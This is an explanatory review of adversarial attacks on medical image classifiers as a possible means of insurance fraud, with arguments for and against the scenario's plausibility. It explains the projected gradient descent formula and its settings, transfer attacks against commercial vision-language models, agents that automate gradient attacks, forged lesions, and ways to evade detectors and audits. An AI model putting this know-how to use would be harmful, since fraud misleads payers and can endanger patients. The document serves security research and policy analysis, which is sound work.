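# Insurance fraud and billing manipulation as attack scenarios for medical AI

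## How medical claims are decided and how an image can mislead a model

In research on medical AI security, insurance fraud and billing manipulation are scenarios in which someone alters the data that software reads to get approval for a payment, treatment or drug that would otherwise be denied. The data may be a scan, a photograph, a clinical note or a list of billing codes. Researchers have focused mostly on images because a change too small for a person to see can reverse the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "benign" and "malignant". In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues misled three medical classifiers this way and described who might profit from doing so. A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues presented the argument to a policy audience in *Science*.

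Most of this literature concerns the United States, where many doctors earn a fee for each service and both sides of a bill have money at stake. The provider is the hospital, clinic, doctor or dentist that gives the care, and its request for payment is called a claim. The payer may be a private insurer such as Aetna or a public scheme such as Medicare, the federal programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Whether an altered image could affect a payment depends on how the payer processes the claim.

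### A mole, from visit to payment

A dermatologist examines a patient's dark mole, often through a lighted magnifier called a dermatoscope, and may photograph it. Insurance coverage for removing the mole depends on whether the removal is medically necessary or cosmetic. Under Aetna's coverage policy *Benign Skin Lesion Removal*, removal is medically necessary if the mole meets any one of seven criteria. These include bleeding, repeated rubbing by a waistband, a worrying biopsy result and a suspicious appearance, which Aetna defines as asymmetry, a ragged border, uneven colour, a diameter above six millimetres, or change over time.

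Appearance therefore matters, but the payer normally receives it as a written description. CGS (2023), one of the private contractors that process Medicare claims, covers mole removal only if the medical record clearly documents a listed sign such as pain, recent enlargement or a change in pigment. A billing column in Ophthalmology Management warns doctors that writing only "irritated skin lesion" is not enough.

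Some treatments require the payer's approval in advance, called prior authorization. This is one form of utilization review, the payer's check on whether care is or was medically necessary. A small excision often needs no such approval. When a payer does require it, the provider sends the planned codes with supporting records, which is the earliest a payer might see an image. UnitedHealthcare's *Medical Records Documentation Used for Reviews* (2026) lists the records the company may request and is 45 pages long.

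The dermatologist then cuts out the mole and sends it to a laboratory, where a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. Someone can then write the claim, which carries a diagnosis code for what the patient has (codes beginning D22 cover ordinary moles) and a procedure code for what the doctor did. Codes 11400 to 11446 cover the removal of a benign growth, and a separate series beginning at 11600 covers the removal of a malignant one. WPS (2024), another Medicare contractor, instructs that the growth's location and size determine the exact code within a series. The choice of series depends on the pathologist's findings, so the tissue, not a photograph, normally determines whether the claim describes a cancer. The claim also lists the patient, the provider, the date and the charge, but it contains no picture.

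Software at the payer checks the claim first. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, publishes its procedure in *Chapter 3 Revisions (Segment 1) in Publication (Pub.) 100-08 Program Integrity Manual* (2024). The checks, known as edits, compare one field of the claim with another or with the patient's history. An edit may test whether the diagnosis justifies the procedure (pernicious anaemia justifies a vitamin B12 injection, for example), whether the setting fits the service, or whether the provider has billed the service too often in a given period. Each edit can pay all or part of the claim, deny it, or suspend it for a person to review. The industry calls a decision made by software alone auto-adjudication. CMS allows automatic denials only where a clear written policy establishes that the service is always uncovered, miscoded or improperly billed. All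 of these edits use codes, dates and identifiers, not images.

Medicare receives too many claims for its contractors to review each one, so they concentrate on services and providers whose billing looks unusual, often starting with a probe of 20 to 40 claims. If a contractor cannot decide from the claim alone, it asks the provider for records. The provider usually has 45 days to send them, and the contractor denies the claim if they do not arrive. A licensed clinician, such as a nurse or physician, must judge medical necessity by reading the whole file, building a picture of the patient over time, and comparing it with the coverage policy. CMS forbids its main claims contractors to deny a payment merely because a claim fails a single criterion of a screening tool, which would complicate any plan to let one classifier's output decide a Medicare claim.

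That file may include a photograph of the mole, and here a payer's reviewer can normally see it. Until recently, providers mostly sent these files by fax or mail. Faxing reduces a picture to coarse black and white, which would probably destroy most pixel-level tampering. CMS's *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026) announced the first national standard for sending supporting documents electronically, including X-rays and other imaging. Providers and payers that exchange such documents electronically must comply by May 2028. The standard covers how images are sent for claims, but it doesn't cover prior authorization or whether software interprets the images on arrival.

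A claim can still be reviewed after it is paid. CMS's *Medicare Claim Review Programs* describes contractors that collect records for a random sample of claims each year to estimate how much Medicare pays in error, and recovery auditors who look for overpayments and underpayments. An audit can give one reviewer the photograph, the doctor's notes and the pathologist's report together, long after payment.

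### Error, upcoding and fraud

A claim might carry the code for a malignant excision, which pays more, even though the pathologist found the mole benign. If a clerk misread the report, this is an honest error, and the payer corrects the amount. If the practice does this habitually, it is upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service or a sicker patient than the facts support. The mistaken claim and the upcoded claim look the same on paper. Payers have a counterpart, downcoding, in which they replace the billed code with a cheaper one.

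The law distinguishes fraud from abuse by the state of mind behind it. Medicare Learning Network's *Medicare Fraud & Abuse*, a CMS booklet for providers, defines fraud as, among other things, knowingly submitting false claims or misrepresenting facts to obtain a federal payment not otherwise due. It classes upcoding as "abuse", a looser category of practices that cost the programme money unnecessarily, and adds that the line between abuse and fraud depends on the facts, the circumstances, intent and knowledge. A provider who bills Medicare certifies that it earned the payment. Deliberate ignorance is not a defence, and Medicare Learning Network warns that trying to collect is illegal if the provider "knew or should have known" that the claim was false. Medicare Learning Network's *Avoiding Medicare Fraud & Abuse* (2017) lists penalties ranging from non-payment and civil fines to exclusion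 from all federal health programmes and criminal liability.

### How a small change misleads a classifier

To a classifier, a photograph is a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The model combines them, using internal weights fixed during training, into a probability for each category. During training, engineers adjust the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. An attacker does the reverse: the weights stay as they are, and the attacker adjusts the image so that the loss goes up. The result is an adversarial perturbation, a small, calculated change to an input that makes a model give a wrong answer. A standard recipe, and the one Finlayson and colleagues followed in 2018 for their invisible alterations, is projected gradient descent. It repeats a single step:

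$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

- $x$ is the original image and $x^{t}$ is the image after $t$ steps.
- $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's weights and $y$ the correct label.
- $\nabla_{x} L$, the gradient, gives for every pixel value how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly.
- $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction of each entry, up or down, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step.
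- $S$ is the set of permitted changes, most often all those that move no pixel value by more than a limit $\varepsilon$.
- $\Pi$, the projection, pulls any value that has strayed past the limit back to it.

The 2018 paper uses $\varepsilon$ for both the step size and the limit, but these are separate quantities, and the step size is usually written $\alpha$. Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 steps with a limit of 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about 5 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image, so a pixel at level 120 could end up between 115 and 125.

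The common explanation for why such small changes are enough, also given in the 2018 paper, is that these models are built largely from linear pieces, and in a linear model small changes add up. A toy model might multiply each pixel value by a weight and sum the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has the same size $w$, and every value moves by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 0.02 × 150,528 × $w$, or about 3,011$w$. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts the score by only about 8$w$, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel.

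This is why a classifier can be accurate on ordinary images and still fail on a doctored one. Finlayson and colleagues point out in *Science* that the calculated perturbation in a doctored image would almost never arise by chance. A wrong billing code might be a clerk's typing mistake, but an investigator who could compare the submitted file with the original and found such a perturbation would have strong evidence of fraud.

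Computing the gradient in the formula requires the model's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. A transfer attack is a black-box attack in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a stand-in model and uses it against the real one, hoping both make the same mistake. Finlayson and colleagues called their transfer tests black-box, but their stand-in shared the target's architecture, and NIST would class an attacker who knows that much as "gray-box".

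### What a threat model contains

Showing that a classifier can fail does not show that anyone would try to make it fail. To judge whether an attack is plausible, security researchers use a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, know and can change, and what stops them.

The result an attacker wants depends on the decision being made, and insurers as well as providers can have a motive. In one of the 2018 paper's hypothetical cases, an insurer alters mildly abnormal eye images so that fewer patients qualify for surgery it would have to cover.

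| Decision | Who could gain from an altered image |
|---|---|
| Payment of a claim | A provider paid for a service the payer would have refused; a payer, if the alteration hides a condition it must cover |
| Prior authorization | A patient who gets the treatment and the provider who delivers it; a payer, if the request fails |
| Approval of a drug or device | The company that makes it |
| Entry to a clinical trial | A patient who wants the experimental treatment; a clinic or company short of participants |

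Suppose, as Finlayson and colleagues do, that an insurer runs a melanoma classifier on the photograph of the mole before paying for the excision. A practice that wants payment for cosmetic removals could alter the photograph before sending it, but it could not change the insurer's software and probably would not know the model's weights. It could try to learn from the insurer's decisions. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is manageable when a program replies instantly but difficult for a practice that gets only one decision per claim. A transfer attack would avoid these queries, but the practice would have to guess what the insurer's model is like. Even if the altered image fooled the classifier, the practice would still face the pathologist's report, any check that the photograph belongs to the patient, the later audit and the prospect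 of prosecution.

A threat model also has to cover easier ways to mislead an image model. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector that relied partly on image classification to find phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples made by real attackers, who had cropped, masked or blurred their images without using optimization.

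## The case that providers would alter images to get paid

On 11 April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its first approval of image software that can make a diagnosis without a clinician. Finlayson and colleagues posted their preprint four days later. They expected payers to begin using such software to confirm diagnoses, and people who already cheat payers to begin manipulating the software. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in *Science* the next year that health care was a plausible "ground zero" for adversarial examples outside the laboratory.

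### Money, payers and medical images

The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, 17.8% of its economy, and Finlayson and colleagues' preprint cites an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. The *Science* article gives $250 billion, but both numbers come from one 2014 article in the *BMJ*, so they do not corroborate each other. The preprint also cites a finding that some physicians bill at the highest allowed level more than 90% of the time. This evidence shows that many providers distort their records when it pays, but none of it concerns images. The inference is that some would also alter images if payment came to depend on them.

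The rest of the case depends on the premise that images will decide payment. Finlayson and colleagues thought it almost inevitable that insurers would ask for an algorithm's confirmation of a diagnosis, because insurers already often demand a particular test as proof and spend millions of dollars on software and staff to find unjustified codes. In 2019 they wrote that many insurers were already beginning to require images and text as proof, but they cited no source and named no insurer. Even if they were right, a payer could collect images for decades and still have a nurse review them instead of an algorithm.

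They also gave technical reasons to think that medical classifiers would be easier to attack than most. Specialists often disagree about what a scan shows, so a reviewer may be unable to say that the software's answer is wrong. Medical images are also highly standardized. Sceptics had pointed out that a self-driving car's camera records a road sign from changing angles and in changing light, which can spoil a perturbation computed for one view. But a technician takes a chest X-ray in a set position at a set exposure, and the attacker can alter the finished file. The attacker loses that advantage if someone faxes the file or compresses it heavily before it reaches the classifier.

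Shared network designs would help the attacker too. Developers built nearly all the successful published models of the time by taking one of a few networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and training it further on medical images. An attacker guessing the design of an insurer's model would have had a short list to choose from, and the preprint adds that peer review would probably make many designs public anyway.

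The last technical premise is that hospital software changes slowly. In 2013 most American hospitals still used the ninth edition of the international list of diagnosis codes, published in 1978, although the tenth had come out in 1990. By one estimate the switch cost large medical centres up to $20 million each and took as long as 15 years. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that a weakness in medical software would persist long after it was discovered. This is a good reason to worry about a classifier installed in a hospital, but a weaker one in the insurance scenario, because an insurer that runs its own classifier could replace it without waiting for hospitals.

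### The 2018 experiment

To show that the attack was technically feasible, Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on well-known medical systems. They designed one to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The second was for detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the third for detecting melanoma in dermatoscope photographs. All three started from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers trained each on public medical images and set aside 12% to 15% for testing.

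They then ran white-box and black-box attacks on the test images with the 20-step method and 0.02 limit described above, pushing every image towards the wrong answer.

They also tried visible patches, small pictures pasted onto the image. They used an optimization program to design each patch to push any image towards a chosen class, regardless of the patch's position or rotation. As a control, they used a patch made from the natural image that the model had most confidently assigned to that class. The control represents what a cheat might manage with ordinary photo-editing software.

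| Images given to the classifier | Eye disease: accuracy | Collapsed lung: accuracy | Melanoma: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

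When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the invisible attack succeeded every time, and the classifiers gave their wrong answers with an average confidence of 100%. Results varied much more in black-box attacks, where the attacker lacked that knowledge. The eye-image classifier was still right about 0.01% of the time, while the melanoma classifier was still right 37.9% of the time on images of moles, the subject of the best-known fraud scenario. Visible patches worked far better in black-box attacks on the melanoma classifier, but anyone who opened the file could see them.

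In the control, natural patches left most answers correct, which shows that calculation matters. But the chest X-ray accuracy figure understates the harm the natural patch did, because accuracy can stay high if most test images are healthy and the model calls nearly everything healthy. Measuring the chance that the model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one avoids this problem. The natural patch lowered that chance from 0.937 to 0.539 for the chest X-ray classifier, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

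The black-box test also favoured the attacker, because the stand-in model and the target were both ResNet-50s. The preprint does not report whether attacks transfer between models of different designs. A dental or dermatology practice would depend on such transfer if it guessed wrongly about an insurer's model.

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) later tested that harder case. It computed image changes on four versions of CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with text, and used them against large commercial models that answer questions about images. A language model scored each attack by how far it shifted the diagnosis in a clinically believable way. With a limit of 16/255, about three times the 2018 limit, the attack scored 0.48 against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.74 against a small open model. With a limit of 4/255, the score against Gemini fell to 0.33.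 An attacker can therefore have some effect without a copy of the target's design, though well short of the near-total failures of 2018.

### The dermatologist, the insurer and the camera lens

Finlayson and colleagues attached a hypothetical fraud to each classifier. In the dermatology example, an insurer is wary of needless surgery after cases like that of a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for it. The insurer requires a classifier to confirm from a photograph that each excision is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist adds noise to the photographs so that the classifier always gives the answer that leads to payment. In the preprint, Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the dermatologist could continue "in perpetuity", but they overlook the pathologist's report and any later audit.

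That objection is weaker against the chest X-ray version. Doctors often use an abnormal X-ray to justify a more expensive procedure, such as a CT scan or a biopsy. If a provider altered the X-ray to get a CT scan approved, the scan might well show a healthy lung, but by then the provider would have performed it and could bill for it. A single mismatch would not look suspicious either, because screening tests often produce false alarms without any fraud.

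In the eye disease example, the insurer cheats. Suppose a government rule requires insurers to cover vitrectomy, an operation that removes the gel inside the eye, for any patient whom an approved classifier diagnoses with diabetic retinopathy. The insurer cannot change the rule, so it adds noise to mildly abnormal images so that fewer patients qualify. The example is medically imprecise, since surgeons normally reserve vitrectomy for advanced disease, but the same logic would apply to a cheaper treatment.

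The scheme works only if the insurer handles the images before they reach a classifier that someone else controls, which is an unusual arrangement. An insurer that ran the classifier itself could simply raise the score needed for approval instead of altering the images. The clinic would also keep its own copy of every image, which a patient could produce on appeal.

An eye doctor could cheat in the opposite direction by fixing a calculated patch to the lens of the clinic's camera. Every photograph would contain the patch from the moment it was taken, and an outside company's classifier would label every eye as diseased. Nobody would have to break into a computer or edit a file, so a check for later changes to the file would find none. The experiment supports only part of this, because Finlayson and colleagues added their patches digitally, and an object touching a lens is usually out of focus.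 A clinic that diagnosed every patient with the disease would also attract payers' existing checks for unusual billing.

### From swapped photographs to altered pixels

A cheat who needs a picture of a melanoma can send a picture of someone else's. Finlayson and colleagues accepted this in *Science* but argued that the fraud would escalate. In their scenario, an insurer starts running mole photographs through a classifier, and cheats respond with image substitution, submitting a real image of another patient or from another date as evidence for a claim. The insurer then uses human audits or technical tests to confirm that each picture shows the right patient. Cheats turn to invisible perturbation only after that, since it changes the classifier's answer and leaves the patient's identifying features in place.

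An insurer would most plausibly require a photograph of a mole during prior authorization, before any tissue has reached the laboratory. Once a dermatologist has removed the mole, the pathologist's report is much better evidence, and an insurer with doubts would ask for that instead. But small excisions often need no prior authorization, so the insurer would have to start requiring it for a minor procedure and then automate the review.

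Providers could plausibly respond to such a rule by substituting images. Substitution takes no technical skill, and it would fool a human reviewer as easily as a classifier because the substituted image does show a melanoma.

It is less certain that payers could stop image substitution. Finlayson and colleagues noted that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, and they proposed two checks. The payer could compare a new image with earlier ones of the same patient, or search past claims for the same picture under another name. The comparison works only if the payer holds an earlier image, which it would for a patient with diabetes who has regular eye photographs but probably not for a person with a newly noticed mole. The search catches only reused pictures. These checks might therefore end substitution in eye screening but leave much of it untouched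 in dermatology, where a dishonest provider would still have no reason to learn a harder method.

If the checks did work, perturbation would be easier to attempt today than in 2018, because AI agents can now do the programming. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and written descriptions of four security tests, including a one-step version of the gradient attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs, for less than a dollar a run. The experiment used tables of patient data, not images, but it suggests that lack of skill is no longer much of an obstacle. Eniolade gave the agents the target model, but a cheat would still need access to the insurer's classifier or a good substitute for it.

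Dishonest providers also have an alternative that hardly existed in 2018. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used ten image editors to produce 30,000 medical images with an added lesion and 30,000 with a lesion removed. Anyone can direct most of these editors with a written request. Such an edit can preserve the rest of the patient's anatomy, so the image could pass an identity check, and a human reviewer can see an added lesion.

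In an earlier experiment, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained a program to insert cancers into mammograms or remove them. The forgeries fooled their diagnostic model on 69.1% of the images it had first classified correctly. Inserting a cancer, as a provider seeking payment would want, worked in 65.5% of cases, while removing one, which would suit an insurer looking for reasons to refuse, worked in 95.5%. Five breast radiologists, looking for forgeries among real images, spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

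Zhou and colleagues also point out that invisible noise leaves the image looking the same, so a radiologist who looks at it may notice that the software's answer doesn't match. If an insurer's safeguards include a human audit, as the *Science* article supposes, a visible forgery may work better for a dishonest provider than invisible noise.

The insurer could also add a detector for perturbed images. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, repeated the three tasks of the 2018 experiment, again with ResNet-50. The attack succeeded almost every time with a perturbation limit of 1/255, nominally a fifth of the earlier one. But the best of their simple detectors separated altered from unaltered images almost perfectly. The perturbation drew the network's attention away from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the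 picture, which left a distinctive pattern in the network's internal values.

Attackers can also adapt to detectors. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) tested five published defences against perturbations computed to fool both the classifier and the defence, and all five failed. However, the attacker in these tests usually knew how the defence worked, which a medical practice would also have to find out about its insurer's defence.

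False alarms would be a problem for the insurer even if attackers didn't adapt to its detector. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add a little random noise to each image and check whether the classifier's output changes sharply, as it tends to when the image has been altered to fool it. On average, their method caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. If an insurer screened a million images at those rates and 100 had been tampered with, it would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 30,000 clean ones, so roughly one alarm in 300 would be correct.

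### Borderline cases and convenient angles

Finlayson and colleagues expected cheats to choose borderline cases, because any dermatologist who opened the file on an obviously harmless mole would wonder why the software had called it malignant. For many moles, no single expert can tell from a photograph whether the growth is benign or cancerous, so a reviewer has no firm basis for overruling the classifier. An image whose score is already close to the threshold also needs a smaller change to cross it.

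Suppose a practice photographs 100 doubtful moles, and a classifier would approve 50 of them for removal from unaltered images. The practice could double its paid excisions by altering the other 50 images. A reviewer who opened any one of those files would find a mole that a reasonable colleague might also have removed. An analyst who looked at the whole practice would have more reason to suspect fraud, because chance and honest judgement would not produce 100 approvals from 100 doubtful moles.

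The protection they give also depends on whether a better test follows. A pathologist can usually settle a question about a mole within days, but there may be no tissue or later test to show what an eye looked like on the day it was photographed, so a dispute over a retinal photograph can remain unresolved. On this point, the eye disease scenario is stronger than the more famous one about moles.

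Rotating an image to a particular angle can change a modern image classifier's answer without falsifying any pixels. Finlayson and colleagues called this a possible "ethical gray zone", since a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle. They cite general research on image classifiers for the effect and report no rotation attack on their own melanoma model. They had trained that model on images rotated through a full circle, a common way to make a model less sensitive to orientation.

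Choosing among genuine photographs raises the same difficulty. A doctor who takes five pictures of a mole may send the clearest, as a careful doctor would, or the one that the software is most likely to approve. If each picture of a doubtful mole had an independent 30% chance of approval, at least one of the five would be approved 83% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because pictures of the same mole resemble each other, and the doctor would need a way to find out how the software scored them.

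Both doctors would have submitted an unedited image of the right patient. Comparing the submitted file with the camera's original would immediately expose calculated noise, but it would find no changes in either doctor's image. Fraud legally requires knowingly misrepresenting facts, and it is hard to say which fact the second doctor has misrepresented. A doctor who sincerely believes that the mole should be removed might see the choice of picture as ordinary advocacy for a patient.

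### Insurance fraud in later papers

Researchers have often named insurance fraud as a reason to study attacks on medical images, but the references they cite give the claim little support. Ma and colleagues wrote that an attacker might manipulate examination reports to commit insurance fraud, citing *Generalizability vs. Robustness* by Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018). The preprint of that paper mentions neither insurance nor fraud. Paschali and colleagues used adversarial images to compare how robust different networks were, and found that accuracy on skin lesions fell by an average of roughly 7 to 24 percentage points. Ma and colleagues also credit them with a fall in accuracy from above 87% to almost zero. That result matches the 2018 experiment by Finlayson and colleagues, so the most likely explanation is that Ma and colleagues mixed up their references.

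Other papers offer no better support. Zhou and colleagues list monetary gain and insurance fraud among the possible motives and cite an earlier article for the list. Li and Liu (2023) wrote in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack* that dishonest people could tamper with diagnoses and that insurance fraud would follow, but they gave no source or example. Their experiment attacked a classifier that detects COVID-19 in CT scans. A one-step attack reduced its accuracy on scans without COVID-19 from 80% to 0%, but the test set had only about 40 such scans.

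Levy and colleagues give a more specific hypothetical, in which someone inserts a lesion into a brain scan to prove that an injury has destroyed a patient's sense of taste. This person wants compensation for an injury rather than payment for medical care.

The wording has become more confident over time. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that manipulations of scans are "not merely hypothetical" and can serve insurance fraud, but they cited other research papers rather than a named case. Eniolade called the economic incentives "real" and illustrated them with an imagined claim that a risk model wrongly approves. In the same passage, Eniolade wrongly described the work of Finlayson and colleagues as covering genomics and clinical risk models. *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* (Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani, 2025) uses a request for help committing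 insurance fraud with a CT scan as its example of something a medical model should refuse.

Several recent papers give a different reason for concern. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska worry about missed cancers and wrong treatment, and Ghosh and colleagues set out to cause a false diagnosis. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) confines the perturbation to the lesion to make it harder to notice, and refers only to potential criminal activities. The technical results in these papers help show whether an attack would work, whatever the motive, but they are not evidence that anyone has tried one for money.

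Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, ran the experiment closest to a payer's own software, using insurance records rather than images. They made small changes to the records so that a fraud detector would accept fraudulent claims as legitimate, and succeeded 99% of the time without knowing the detector's internals or training data. This supports the view that payers' models can be fragile, but it too is a laboratory result.

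Such success rates measure vulnerability and do not forecast how often attacks will happen. *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, a 2026 study of skin cancer images, reports that adding a single misleading word to the material accompanying each image cut the accuracy of three leading models from about 60% to nearly zero. The study is unusually careful to describe this result as an upper bound on vulnerability, not an estimate of the frequency of such attacks.

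In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had yet to be found in health care. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute where two of them worked, said in its summary of their article that adversarial examples had not yet made a significant impact "in the wild". Later papers that name insurance fraud as a motive add better attacks and better detectors, but none identifies an altered image that someone sent to a payer.

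## The case that the scenario is implausible

The *Science* article by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues came out on 21 March 2019. The same day, Matthew Lungren, then associate director of Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, told Axios that "there are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system" (*A blind spot for medical AI*, 2019). A dermatologist who wants payment for removing a harmless mole can falsely write in the notes that it bled. This takes seconds, requires no knowledge of the insurer's software and works just as well on a human reviewer. Lungren doubted that anyone would bother with the harder fraud, but he still saw an urgent need to test medical AI more rigorously before its release.

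In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson conceded that attacks on imaging systems were not "that realistic today", because Finlayson had found no insurer or regulator that used computer vision for approvals. Finlayson also ranked adversarial attacks well below other worries about medical AI, such as models that fail on new groups of patients. Criticism of the preprint had helped shift the *Science* article's focus from images towards billing codes, since insurers were already using machine learning for first-pass decisions on claims.

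A second concession in the FAQ is harder to answer. Even if insurers adopt image software, the fraud requires someone willing to send a perturbed image of the right patient but not a fake image from another patient. Someone willing to do both would normally send the fake, because it takes no computation.

Finlayson recommended an essay by researcher Catherine Olsson on why adversarial examples matter. The post that introduces it, *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, distinguishes open research problems from realistic threats, which journalists and policymakers often fail to do. The 2018 experiment can reveal a defect in image classifiers even if no one ever has a good reason to exploit it.

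### Who has to make invisible changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already made a general version of Lungren's objection. They described the research as a game with rules. Under the usual rules, the attacker receives an image at random, may change it only slightly, and wins if the model's answer changes. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face such limits, and sorted the possibilities by what the attacker may submit:

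- **Indistinguishable change:** the attacker must start from a given input, and no person may be able to tell the altered version from it.
- **Content-preserving change:** the attacker starts from a given input but may change it visibly if the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to evade copyright software, and the viewers will put up with it.
- **Non-suspicious input:** anything that a person would take for a real input.
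- **Content-constrained input:** anything that delivers a particular payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email.
- **Unconstrained input:** anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises faces.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) reports finding no compelling example of an attack that required the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original. The paper accepts that subtlety might help an attacker deny wrongdoing or escape notice for longer, but argues that an attacker who could not manage it might still succeed with a visible change or a different starting image.

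The examples that other researchers had used were unconvincing. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. A driver who alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it only triggers a human review. If someone alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, a bank teller may notice the mismatch and reverse the payment, so ordinary forgery may work better.

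Medical billing differs from the number plate case because an insurer that has approved a claim may have no reason to look at it again. It is closer to the cheque case because a later reader can compare the photograph with the pathologist's report.

An insurer normally sees only the photograph that the practice submits. That photograph has to look like a genuine picture of the patient's mole, but it does not have to match the original, so the practice could make the mole visibly darker or more ragged. If the insurer did obtain the original, comparing the files would expose an invisible change as readily as a visible one. Invisible noise has a clear advantage only in narrower circumstances, such as when a second doctor compares the photograph with the patient's skin.

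*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) defends the laboratory practice of limiting attacks to small, bounded noise. It argues that such noise is more feasible than visible edits, and therefore likelier, because it is guaranteed to look realistic and does not change the image unpredictably. This argument is weaker now that the image editors Chen and colleagues used in 2026 have made convincing visible edits easier.

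Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and waits for the model to make a mistake. The 2018 melanoma classifier was wrong on 12.4% of unaltered images. If it erred that often on harmless moles, a practice that submitted 100 of them would get about 12 approved.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly dissented. In his view, the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. This is a good defence of calculated perturbations. A practice with a reliable perturbation could use it on every borderline mole, rather than wait for mistakes without being able to choose which claims succeed.

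### What attackers do in practice

The phishing study that NIST describes comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Of the 100 evasive pages it examined, 25 altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 used cropping, and six left out both the name and the logo. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures, and said in a 2023 talk that they had found no evidence in it of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

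The phishing evidence may miss gradient attacks, however, because the researchers took their sample from pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. A successful gradient attack often makes a classifier confidently wrong, as it did in 2018, so such pages could have passed through without entering the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to tell a calculated example from an educated guess, and their talk ended with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, in this case to evade network intrusion detectors, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese.

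The study shows that people do alter images when money depends on an image classifier's output, as Finlayson predicted. But they seem to use the easiest alteration that works, as Lungren would expect.

Apruzzese and colleagues also stress that a model is only one part of a larger system. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first three check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity, and only the last examines content with the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer cannot tell which layer was responsible. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if ordinary users cannot easily see how it works and get only delayed or ambiguous feedback.

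A payer's claims process fits that description. A refusal might come from mismatched codes, a missing record or an image classifier. Finlayson's own conversations with clinicians support the comparison, since most said they got no formal feedback on what insurers' systems were doing.

Attacks also take up the attackers' own time. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team made only 320 queries, but two people spent 42 days on it. A single competitor who used 608 queries finished in 12 days. Researchers usually count queries, which would make the slower attack look like less work. AI agents have since reduced the programming work, but they cannot make an insurer answer claims any faster.

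Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that gaining access to a medical scan and altering it undetected takes considerably more effort than altering the patient's medical record. They have an intruder in mind, and a dishonest provider would not need to break in. But the provider could also write a false sentence in the record more easily than perturb the scan.

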